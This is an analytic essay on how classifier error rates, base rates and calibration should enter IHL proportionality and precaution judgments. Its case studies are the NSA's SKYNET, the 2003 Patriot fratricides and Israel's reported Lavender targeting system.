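# How error rates of machine-learning classifiers should enter proportionality and precaution judgments in war

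## What the law asks of an attacker, and how a target list is made

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its main written rules on attacks date from 1977. Armed forces now use machine-learning classifiers to propose targets. These programs learn from labelled examples to sort people or objects into groups. Classifiers make mistakes, and their users can sometimes estimate how often.

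Suppose a classifier has analyzed a city's phone and movement records and given a commander a list of 200 suspected fighters. Analysts found civilians on earlier lists from the same software, so she expects ten or twenty of the new names to be wrong, but nobody can tell her which. May she approve strikes on the people listed, and what must she do first? IHL sets no numerical limit on error, and lawyers disagree about how the error rate should affect her decision, though they all argue from the same few treaty articles. Some treat the rate as one of many facts that a reasonable commander weighs. Some would require her to measure and reduce it as a precaution, and some would count the chance of a mistaken target as part of the expected civilian harm. Others deny that statistics about a group can ever make one person a lawful target.

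### The rules on attacks

The articles belong to *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction, which is that the parties must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Many writers also use "military objective" for people who may be attacked. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and a few related categories, and Article 51(3) protects them from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

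When an armed group does not wear uniforms, its fighters are harder to distinguish from civilians. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, a party to such a conflict may target only fighters, and civilians while they directly participate in hostilities. A classifier meant to identify "members" of the group therefore depends on a category that is somewhat difficult to define even in law.

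Under Article 50(1) of the treaty, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a narrower rule for objects. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that an object is not serving military action, but only if it is normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers its rule.

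Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, attacks using a method or means that cannot be directed at one, and attacks using a method or means whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. The clause about methods matters for classifiers because a method that picked out fighters and civilians almost at random would be hard to reconcile with it.

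Under the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker may expect it to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

Article 57 sets out what attackers must do before and during an attack to comply with these prohibitions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful (target verification). They must choose weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental civilian harm, and refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, and give effective advance warning of attacks that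 may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires them to choose the one that endangers civilians least.

These rules treat two kinds of civilian death differently. If the commander in the example approves a strike on a real fighter and the blast kills the fighter's neighbour, the neighbour's death is incidental, and proportionality governs it. If the man on the list was actually a shopkeeper, he was the object of the attack, and the rules on distinction, doubt and verification govern the mistake. It is disputed whether proportionality also applies in that case.

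### Which states the rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Both are still bound by customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. *Assessing the Authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study*, by Milanovic and Sivakumaran, describes the 2005 study in which the ICRC set out 161 rules that it regards as customary. They include distinction (Rule 1), the ban on indiscriminate attacks (Rule 11), proportionality (Rule 14), precautions in attack (Rule 15) and target verification (Rule 16). The United States objected in 2007 that the study relied too heavily on manuals and resolutions and too little on what armies do in operations.

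A speaker at a Sanremo roundtable published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) said that custom is widely accepted to require certain precautions, but that states disagree about the exact scope and phrasing of the customary rule compared with Article 57. The speaker was giving personal views, not those of the Israel Defense Forces. In practice, military lawyers from parties and non-parties can work from one framework. For example, *The Law of Targeting*, a set of worked situations, brought together legal advisers from the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

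The rule on doubt has changed the most. For years the United States held that no law required a presumption of civilian status and that such a presumption would be unwise in operations. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) describes the reversal of that view in July 2023, when the Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual to recognise a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". That wording leaves room for argument when the information is a classifier's output.

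### What is feasible, and the view from before the attack

Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, which is less than all possible precautions. States discussed the word "feasible" at length when they drafted the treaty. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) reports that it is usually taken to mean practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Whether a check is feasible therefore depends partly on whether it may slow an operation, tie up analysts, expose the attacker's own troops or let a real target escape. Wolf goes further, treating a precaution as feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. The treaty's wording does not require that reading, which replaces the question of what is practicable with a weighing of lives against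 military advantage.

On either reading, cost is a legitimate argument here in a way that it is not elsewhere. An army may argue that giving each reviewer another hour per name would cost too much, but, as Wolf points out, it may not argue that the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects is too expensive to obey. Much of the dispute over error rates concerns better checking, which the law allows an attacker to argue is too expensive.

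What is feasible also depends on the circumstances. When Algeria joined the protocol, it declared that "feasible" covers what a party can do in the situation it faces, with "the information and means available at the time" (text reproduced in WIPO's treaty collection). On that view, an army with drones overhead and analysts to spare would have to do more than an army without them.

The proportionality rule refers to harm that "may be expected" and advantage "anticipated", so the test is what the attacker could foresee when deciding, not how many people died. An attacker can breach Article 57 by failing to check the target, even if the strike kills only fighters. A strike that kills a family can be lawful if the attacker took every feasible precaution and had no reason to expect the family to be there. This is reasonable because commanders decide with incomplete information, and judging them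 by the outcome would condemn careful people and acquit careless ones because of luck.

But an attacker cannot rely on ignorance, because the duty to verify requires it to seek out information. Wolf quotes a summary of this duty by the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. According to the committee, a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about potential targets and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them. The US manual emphasizes timely decisions and good-faith assessments of the information at hand. The two positions are compatible, but they can lead to different conclusions when an army could have learned something and did not. An error rate measured last month is information available before the strike. If no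 one measured it, the question is whether someone should have.

### From candidate to strike

Armies spread these judgments over many desks. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sets out the joint targeting cycle of NATO, the process by which the alliance selects and ranks targets and matches a response to them. For targets that planners know about in advance, it works roughly like this:

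1. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, defines which sets of targets may enter the process at all, and the commander issues guidance.
2. Analysts find an entity of interest, describe it, locate it and assess its significance. If the file meets the standard, the entity goes on a Candidate Target List.
3. Quality control tests whether the supporting intelligence is accurate and current.
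4. Validation considers whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement. The target then goes on the Joint Target List, or on a restricted or no-strike list.
5. Staff nominate and rank validated targets, consider which weapons would suit and assess proportionality. Those that win approval make up the Joint Prioritized Target List, which goes to the units that will carry out the strikes.
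6. Before firing, the unit must obtain positive identification, meaning that it must determine that the person or object in front of it is the validated target.

The last step checks only that the person in the sights is the person in the file, so it offers less protection than its name suggests. If the file wrongly describes a shopkeeper as a fighter, a perfect identification still leads the unit to the shopkeeper. An error about status has to be caught earlier, during development, quality control or validation, unless the unit happens to see something on the day that reveals it.

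NATO uses dynamic targeting for targets that turn up too late for this procedure. Staff apply the same criteria, but less formally and in much less time, and the file may contain less information.

A classifier can be used at several points in the targeting cycle, and its mistakes have different effects at each. It can propose that a person belongs to a class of people whom lawyers have already judged to be lawful targets, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly does. A classifier can also help identify and locate someone already on the list, for instance by checking that a flagged phone is at a given address, as Israel's Habsora system reportedly does. And it can produce a bystander estimate, a forecast of how many civilians near the target the attack will kill or injure. A wrong estimate distorts the proportionality assessment even when the file describes the target correctly.

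Wolf observes that some attacks require only one of the first two tasks. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform needs only to classify him, and a pilot sent to attack a particular bridge needs only to identify it. A list compiled from data requires both, often well apart in time. Identification can fail even when the classification was correct, because the phone has passed to a cousin or the family has moved. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war was a failure of identification, since the attackers mistook the embassy for a different building. Wolf argues that the duty to verify must cover every stage, because careless identification would otherwise undo even the most careful legal judgment. Sari reaches much the same conclusion from the text of Article 57, reading the duty as attached to the actual person or object selected for attack and as continuing until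 someone has identified it. The purpose of the rule strongly supports this view, and if it is right, putting a name on a list cannot complete the verification.

All this is current practice, and it is getting faster. Every US combatant command already uses Maven, a platform that combines video, satellite images and other intelligence to detect and classify objects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. The title of a report by Tucker (2026) shows the speed developers are aiming for: *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

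### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Lavender, Habsora and Maven are decision-support systems, meaning software that proposes targets or estimates to a human who makes the decision. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons defines one as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Sari distinguishes the two by their physical effect. A decision-support system produces assessments and recommendations, and at least one human decision must come between these and any use of force. An autonomous weapon applies the force itself, so it also falls under the rules on weapons.

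Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on orders as much as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites Altius, a drone by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether it attacks, so in the field it runs as a semi-autonomous weapon. The Pentagon uses that term for a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected. A 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive containing these definitions.

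Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in who verifies a target and when. The operator of an autonomous weapon may choose only a category, such as enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to find particular ones. Sari reads the ICRC as requiring the operator to finish verifying targets before launch, and answers that this is impossible while nobody yet knows which tank the weapon will hit. A decision-support system avoids this problem because it delivers its list before anyone attacks, and a person who can reject a name then decides. Sari warns, however, that in some cases the software may narrow that decision to confirming the name.

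## What a false-positive rate says about a name on the list

Suppose a commander has a list of 200 names produced by software, and the developer tells her that the software wrongly marks 1% of civilians. The number of civilians on her list could easily be 50, or 150, rather than the two she might expect from taking 1% of 200. The 1% is a share of all the civilians the classifier examined, nearly all of whom it left off the list. She needs to know what share of the people on the list are civilians.

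### Four outcomes and two error rates

A classifier that separates fighters from civilians can list a fighter (a true positive), miss a fighter (a false negative), list a civilian (a false positive), or leave a civilian off (a true negative). An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the size of some group, and much of the confusion about error rates arises because people divide by different groups.

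The false-positive rate is the number of civilians listed divided by the number of civilians examined. The share of the list that is wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery proportion, is that same number divided by the number of names on the list. A classifier may examine a million civilians and list a few thousand names, so the same mistakes can produce a tiny false-positive rate and an alarming false discovery proportion.

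A developer can measure the false-positive rate by running the classifier on a sample of known civilians and counting how many it lists. This is easier than measuring the share of listed people who are civilians, which, unlike the false-positive rate, depends on how many fighters are in the examined population. To calculate that share from the false-positive rate, the commander also needs the base rate (the share of the examined population who are fighters) and the sensitivity (the share of real fighters whom the classifier lists).

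### Working out the wrong share

In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters, a base rate of 3%. The classifier identifies 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 1% of the civilians as fighters.

- Fighters listed: 90% of 30,000, or 27,000.
- Civilians listed: 1% of 970,000, or 9,700.
- Names on the list: 36,700.
- Wrong share: 9,700 divided by 36,700, or 26%.

If the commander's 200 names are a fair sample of that list, about 53 of them are civilians.

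If the same classifier is used in a city where only 3,000 of the 1,000,000 adults are fighters, it lists 2,700 fighters and 9,970 civilians. Its false-positive rate is still 1%, but 79% of the people on the list are civilians.

In general, if b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

wrong share = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb]

It is easier to see what drives the result if one asks how many civilians the list contains for each fighter:

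civilians per fighter = (f / s) × ((1 − b) / b)

The first factor describes the classifier and the second describes the population, so testing the classifier on known civilians cannot measure the second. The first factor is 1/90 in both cities. The second is about 32 in the city with 30,000 fighters and about 332 in the city with 3,000. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.36 civilians per fighter on the list in the first city and 3.7 in the second.

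Suppose the commander would accept a list on which 10% of the names are wrong, the figure journalists have reported for Israel's Lavender. If the list includes 27,000 fighters, it can also include 3,000 of the 970,000 civilians, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. In the city with 3,000 fighters, the rate would have to be about 0.03%. Catching more fighters would hardly help. If the classifier in the first city caught all 30,000 but still marked 1% of civilians, the share of wrong names would fall only from 26% to 24%.

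Overall accuracy, the share of all people whom the classifier sorts correctly, is an even worse guide. It is 98.7% in the first city and 99.0% in the second, although most names on the first city's list are right and most on the second's are wrong. A program that listed nobody would be 99.7% accurate in the second city.

In a real war the base rate is uncertain, because armed groups do not publish their membership. If the first city actually had 15,000 fighters instead of 30,000, the wrong share would be 42%. The base rate also changes during a campaign. If an army killed or captured nine in ten of the 30,000 fighters and then ran the same software again, the wrong share would be roughly that of the second city, and probably higher, since the classifier would already have missed many of the remaining fighters. Last year's wrong share is therefore a poor estimate of this year's, even if the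 software has not changed.

### Moving the threshold

Many classifiers give each person a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which people go on the list. A higher threshold keeps more civilians off but misses more fighters. The table continues the example of the city with 30,000 fighters, and its middle row is the case already worked out. The strict setting catches 50% of fighters and marks 0.1% of civilians, while the loose one catches 97% and marks 5%. These percentages are invented, but the pattern is typical of a classifier whose scores for fighters and civilians overlap.

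| Threshold | Fighters listed | Fighters missed | Civilians listed | Wrong share of the list | Wrong share of the names this setting adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15,000 | 15,000 | 970 | 6% | |
| Middle | 27,000 | 3,000 | 9,700 | 26% | 42% |
| Loose | 29,100 | 900 | 48,500 | 63% | 95% |

Wolf describes this trade-off as a dilemma because listing fewer civilians is desirable on humanitarian grounds but means missing more fighters, which is militarily undesirable. He would have the commander quantify both and weigh them. For that comparison, the last column is the relevant one. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one would add 2,100 fighters and 38,800 civilians to the list. The new list's overall wrong share of 63% makes this move look much better than it is, because it averages the new names with the old ones.

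### Calibration, and what an average hides

The people just above the threshold are usually the least likely on the list to be fighters. A commander can take account of that if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies. For example, of the people the classifier rates as 80% likely to be fighters, 80% are fighters.

Wolf gives an example with a profile of ten proxy features, which are traits that correlate with being a lawful target but do not make a person one. Someone who shows all ten has a 90% probability of being a target. With nine, the probability is 80% or 75%, depending on which is missing, and with eight it may be 70%. Other traits lower the probability, and in his example learning that the person is a woman cuts it to 0.1%. If a list includes everyone with at least eight of the ten features, the average share of people on it who are not lawful targets is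 between 10% and 30%, but that average is not the probability that any particular person on the list is there wrongly.

The risk for an individual name can differ greatly from the average. Suppose 20 of the commander's 200 names, or 10%, belong to civilians. Every name might have the same 10% chance of belonging to a civilian, or 150 names might have a 2% chance and the other 50 a 34% chance, which also averages 10%. In the second case, she could send the 50 for further checks and lose little time on the rest. If she has only the average, she will treat a one-in-three chance of attacking a civilian the same as a one-in-fifty chance.

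A score can also rank people well without being a probability. Wolf takes the reported Lavender rating, from 1 to 100, to express the probability that a resident of Gaza was a militant. That may be right, but a rating of 90 can be read as a 90% probability only if somebody has checked that nine in ten people with that rating were militants. Without that check, the rating shows only that the software ranked those people above people rated 80.

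A score calibrated on one population can be wrong for another. Suppose a score meant a 90% chance of being a fighter in the city with 30,000 fighters. In the city with 3,000, the same score would mean about a 47% chance, even if the traits separated fighters from civilians just as well in both cities. Scores can also be right on average but badly wrong for a small group. Reporters and drivers who travel as militants do might all receive high scores even though nearly all of them are civilians, and they would be too few to noticeably change the overall figures.

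### One name for two measures

Legal writing on targeting does not always distinguish the false-positive rate from the share of a target list that is wrong. Wolf defines the rate of false positives as the rate at which people or objects outside the class of targets are "falsely classified as belonging to a class of targets", which is a share of civilians. But in one of his examples, people who fully match a profile are targets with 99% probability, and he concludes that the rate of false positives is 1 in 100. That figure is the share of people on the list who are civilians. For the same example he gives a false-negative rate of 1 in 2, which he does calculate as a share of all real targets. Another example, in which two of ten "potential targets classified" are false positives, also seems to count errors among the people listed.

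In the city with 30,000 fighters, a profile that half of them match would list 15,000 fighters. If "1 in 100" means one in 100 civilians, the list also includes 9,700 civilians, who make up 39% of the names. If it means one in 100 names on the list, it includes about 150 civilians.

Most of Wolf's argument holds despite the slip. He says that a precaution which halves the error rate does more good when the rate is high, and this is true of either measure. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for his suggestion that an "extremely high" rate of false positives, if human operators do not correct it, might make the method indiscriminate. Few people would call a 1% rate extremely high, yet it produced a list that was 79% civilians. The classifier still did 70 times better than chance, since 200 adults picked at random from that city would include, on average, fewer than one fighter, while 200 names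 from the classifier would include about 43. Whether such a method is indiscriminate is a legal question, and lawyers cannot begin to answer it until they know which rate they have been given.

### SKYNET: seven couriers among 55 million phones

Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran into these problems when they used a program called SKYNET to try to find al-Qaeda couriers from mobile-phone records in Pakistan. Their slides, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015), are dated 5 June 2012.

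The NSA's *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning* describes how analysts tested their classifiers on seven phones that they attributed to known couriers. For each phone, they trained a classifier on the other six and checked whether it could find the one held back. They also drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. An early classifier, which compared each phone with the couriers' average profile, falsely flagged 20% of the random phones when its threshold was set to miss half the couriers. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees trained on random parts of the data, cut this to 0.18% at the same miss rate. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008% after the analysts added training examples from phones named in intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

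The three decimal places make that last figure look much more reliable than it is. It amounts to eight phones in 100,000, and the miss rate beside it comes from only seven couriers. The slides also give an average for how highly the program ranked the held-back couriers, where a larger fraction is better. The extra training examples lowered this average from about 1/10 to 1/14, a slightly worse result.

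The analysts ran the classifier on about 55 million phones. If the test rates had held there, a rate of 0.18% would have wrongly flagged 99,000 phones, and a rate of 0.008% would have flagged 4,400. Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, give 15,000 for the lower rate because they apply it to Pakistan's whole population. Even at the lower rate, with a threshold that misses half the couriers, Pakistan would have needed 8,800 courier phones for half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers.

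The analysts did not have to act on everything above the threshold, and they looked mainly at the top of the ranking. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had selected them for surveillance. Random choice would have produced fewer than one. Six of the top 100 were tasked, which the slides present as a 46-fold improvement over chance. That is a real achievement, but the other 94 had no such confirmation. Some of them may have belonged to couriers whom nobody had noticed. Because tasking shows only that the agency already suspected someone, it may also have been wrong about some of the six.

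On one slide, the highest score among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore went to a phone that the analysts attributed to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide recorded his employer and also labelled him a member of al-Qaeda. Grothoff and Porup describe him as the highest-rated target overall, which overstates what the slide shows. They also note that he often travelled to areas of militant activity to interview insurgents. The program was used to find people who travelled like couriers, and reporters who cover militants travel that way too. Zaidan may have been a useful lead for an agency choosing whose calls to study. But as a journalist he was a civilian, and a strike list drawn up from the same scores could have included him.

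Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, was one of two outside experts who criticised the method in Grothoff and Porup's article. He called the evaluation "completely bullshit" if the agency had trained and tested the program on the same records. According to the slides, the analysts did hold back each phone in turn, which partly answers that criticism. Ball's complaint that there were far too few known couriers is harder to answer. The seven also came from one known cluster, according to the article, while the 100,000 other phones were scattered at random across the country. Finding the seventh member of a group after studying the other six is easier than finding a courier unconnected to them, and Ball expected the program to miss militants who differed from its examples. The extra training phones may have made this worse, because the analysts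 had kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns and so trained the program to favour those patterns.

Ball also explained that the analysts accepted missing half the couriers because innocent people far outnumber real targets. Lowering the threshold to catch slightly more targets would therefore flag thousands more innocent people.

George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London, responded to the figure of 99,000 by pointing out that the base rate would be higher if the agency ran the classifier only on people within two steps of known suspects in a network of contacts. Real targets would be much more common in that group, and the classifier would flag fewer innocent people. His arithmetic is right, and it is one reason some lawyers want armies to limit where such systems operate. But his argument assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same, and the NSA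 measured its rate on random phones. A militant's cousin or landlord resembles a militant more than a random Pakistani does, so the rate in the smaller group would probably be higher.

The slides do not show that anyone died because of a SKYNET score. Grothoff and Porup's headline suggests that people did, but they concede in the article that they do not know what happened to the people flagged, or whether analysts reviewed each profile first.

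### The Patriot in 2003: rare targets, crowded skies

The Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, sorts radar tracks into aircraft and several kinds of missile. It uses criteria that engineers programmed, not ones it learned from examples, and the people it killed by mistake in Iraq in 2003 were allied aircrew, not civilians. But the same arithmetic applies, and investigators later established what each Patriot missile had been fired at.

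A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) reported that Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. That is about 4,600 friendly flights for each enemy missile, though the board gave the ratio as 4,000 to one. Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) counts 11 engagements by US units in all, so two of the 11, or 18%, were mistakes.

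Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 0.005%, but that figure depends on what counts as one examination. The board pointed out that with about 60 Patriot units deployed, there may have been millions of occasions on which a unit observed a friendly aircraft, so "even very-low-probability failures" could kill someone. The same applies to software that scores a whole population repeatedly. If a classifier wrongly marked 1% of civilians every week, and each week's mistakes were independent of the last, about 41% of civilians would appear on a list at least once in a year. In practice, the same traits tend to cause errors each time, so the true figure would be lower than 41%, though still above 1%.

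Eleven engagements are too few to estimate precisely what share are mistakes, even though the share here was 18%. If one treats them as a random sample of how the Patriot would perform in similar conditions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The share also differed by the type of target the operators thought they were engaging. They mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, which was one mistake in ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles. They mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and it was the only thing they engaged as one.

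The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a Patriot battery mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. Engineers had based the Patriot's criteria for such missiles on the many types available worldwide, which made them "very broad", and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. Its identification transponder had probably lost power without the aircrew knowing, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. The Patriot operators had about a minute to decide, and they had trained on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the operators had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path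 changed.

Broad criteria work like a low threshold, and they make sense when many missiles are coming. The Defense Science Board observed that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures were well suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles at the defended areas, and the Patriots had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, about 0.2% of the engagements would have been wrong.

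The loss of the F/A-18 eleven days later shows how confirmation can mislead. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported the jet as an incoming missile, the command centre made the same mistake, and a second battery then detected the jet and also identified it as a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the system for decades, attributes the false missile track to electromagnetic interference between radars. He also disputes the Post's report that the command centre ordered the launch. He writes that the officer in charge only told the batteries to make their launchers ready, without realising or remembering that they were in automatic mode and would fire as soon as the launchers were ready.

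Agreement between two sources is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Two independent checks that each pass one in 100 false alarms will together pass one in 10,000. If both make the same mistakes, they will together pass one in 100, as a single check would. A commander who finds that a suspect's call records and movements both suggest membership of an armed group should therefore ask whether both came from the same phone, and who was carrying it.

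## The reported 10 per cent error rate of Israel's Lavender system

Lawyers who argue about error rates in targeting usually have in mind the 10% that journalists reported for Lavender, Israel's software for finding suspected militants in Gaza. The figure comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the reporter Yuval Abraham for the magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used such software in the war that began on 7 October 2023. They spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check what each was in a position to know. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same six interviews, so it is not independent confirmation.

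### What the officers described

Lavender reportedly rates almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers trained it on known operatives, and it looks for other people with similar traits. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and mentions traits such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. The book does not name Lavender, so Lavender's actual features may differ.

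Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. Four of the six said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people at its peak, most of them as junior militants. In earlier wars, the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior operatives, and officers had cross-checked the evidence on each one. After the 7 October attack, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target regardless of rank. This meant tens of thousands of files, more than analysts could build by hand.

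About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, for instance from his voice, because the military wings of the two groups have no women. A civilian man marked by mistake would pass this check.

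Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them seemed to have entered his family home. Human Rights Watch analysed four digital tools the army uses and confirmed that one has this function, but could not confirm how it works. One officer said that when the pace of strikes slowed, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative.

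An officer then had to consider how many civilians the bomb would kill. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, which fell to five and later rose again. On several occasions, the army authorised strikes on battalion or brigade commanders that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. Before this war it had allowed no civilian deaths when attacking low-ranking militants. A US general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State said he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. He said the usual allowance for a low-level commander was zero. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that an army cannot fix one acceptable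 number for a whole category of targets.

The officers disagreed about how long the army bombed junior militants on a large scale. B. said "thousands" of people died. An officer called E. said the mass bombing lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. That would leave little time for it after the army approved automatic use of the lists. Another source said everyone Lavender had marked eventually went into the tracking systems, a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The army may never have attacked many of the 37,000. If 10% of them were civilians, Lavender wrongly listed 3,700 people, and nobody outside the army knows how many of them the army killed.

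### The Israeli military's reply

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this and responded to several of the officers' specific claims. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.

| Reported claim | Who made it | The IDF's answer |
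|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four of the six officers | The database is not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked |
| Officers checked only that the target was male | B. and other officers | Directives require analysts to verify each target independently |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two officers | Procedures require an individual assessment of each target |
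| The army used only unguided bombs against junior militants | Three officers | The clear majority of munitions used in strikes are precision-guided |

The officers described what they did, while the IDF mostly described what its procedures require, so both accounts of the second and third rows could be true if units ignored the procedures. Both could also be right about the bombs, since the officers were talking about junior targets and the IDF about all its strikes. The IDF gave no error rate in its statement and did not dispute the 10%.

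The denial that any such predictive system exists is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. Four days after the investigation appeared, an IDF spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024). According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The main remaining dispute is over how much checking took place between a high score and a strike.

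RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems. It also concludes from the available evidence that the army used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. B.'s account supports this, since he said superiors shouted at his colleagues to bring more targets. But he also defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

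### Ten per cent of what

According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected as targets. The staff judged Lavender correct about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then approved its sweeping use. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200, which developed Lavender, did the checking itself.

Because the staff drew their sample from people on the list, the 10% is the share of listed people who were wrongly included, not the false-positive rate, which is the share of all civilians who were wrongly listed. The size of the list also supports this reading. A false-positive rate of 10% would have put about 227,000 civilians on the list, six times the 37,000 names it contained. If 10% of the list was wrong, the false-positive rate was only about 0.16%. The 90% cannot be Lavender's accuracy across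 the whole population either. Even if all 37,000 names had been wrong and Lavender had also missed 30,000 real fighters, it would have misjudged only 67,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people, or 3%.

The sample was large enough to be useful. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong names runs from about 7% to 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000. What the checkers knew is much more uncertain.

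B. said the army needed the software because Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The staff who checked its results also lacked this routine information. For some names, they may have had an informant's report or an intercepted conversation that Lavender had not used. For others, they may have had only the phone records that had produced the score, and would then tend to repeat the software's mistakes, much as a second Patriot battery in 2003 confirmed the first battery's false detection of a missile.

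Suppose that of 300 people, the checkers could confirm 200 as Hamas members and rule out 30, but found nothing conclusive about the other 70. The error rate is 10% if they count the 70 as correctly identified, 13% if they leave them out, and 33% if they count them as civilians. The last choice is closest to the rule on doubt in Article 50(1). The officers did not explain how the staff handled such cases.

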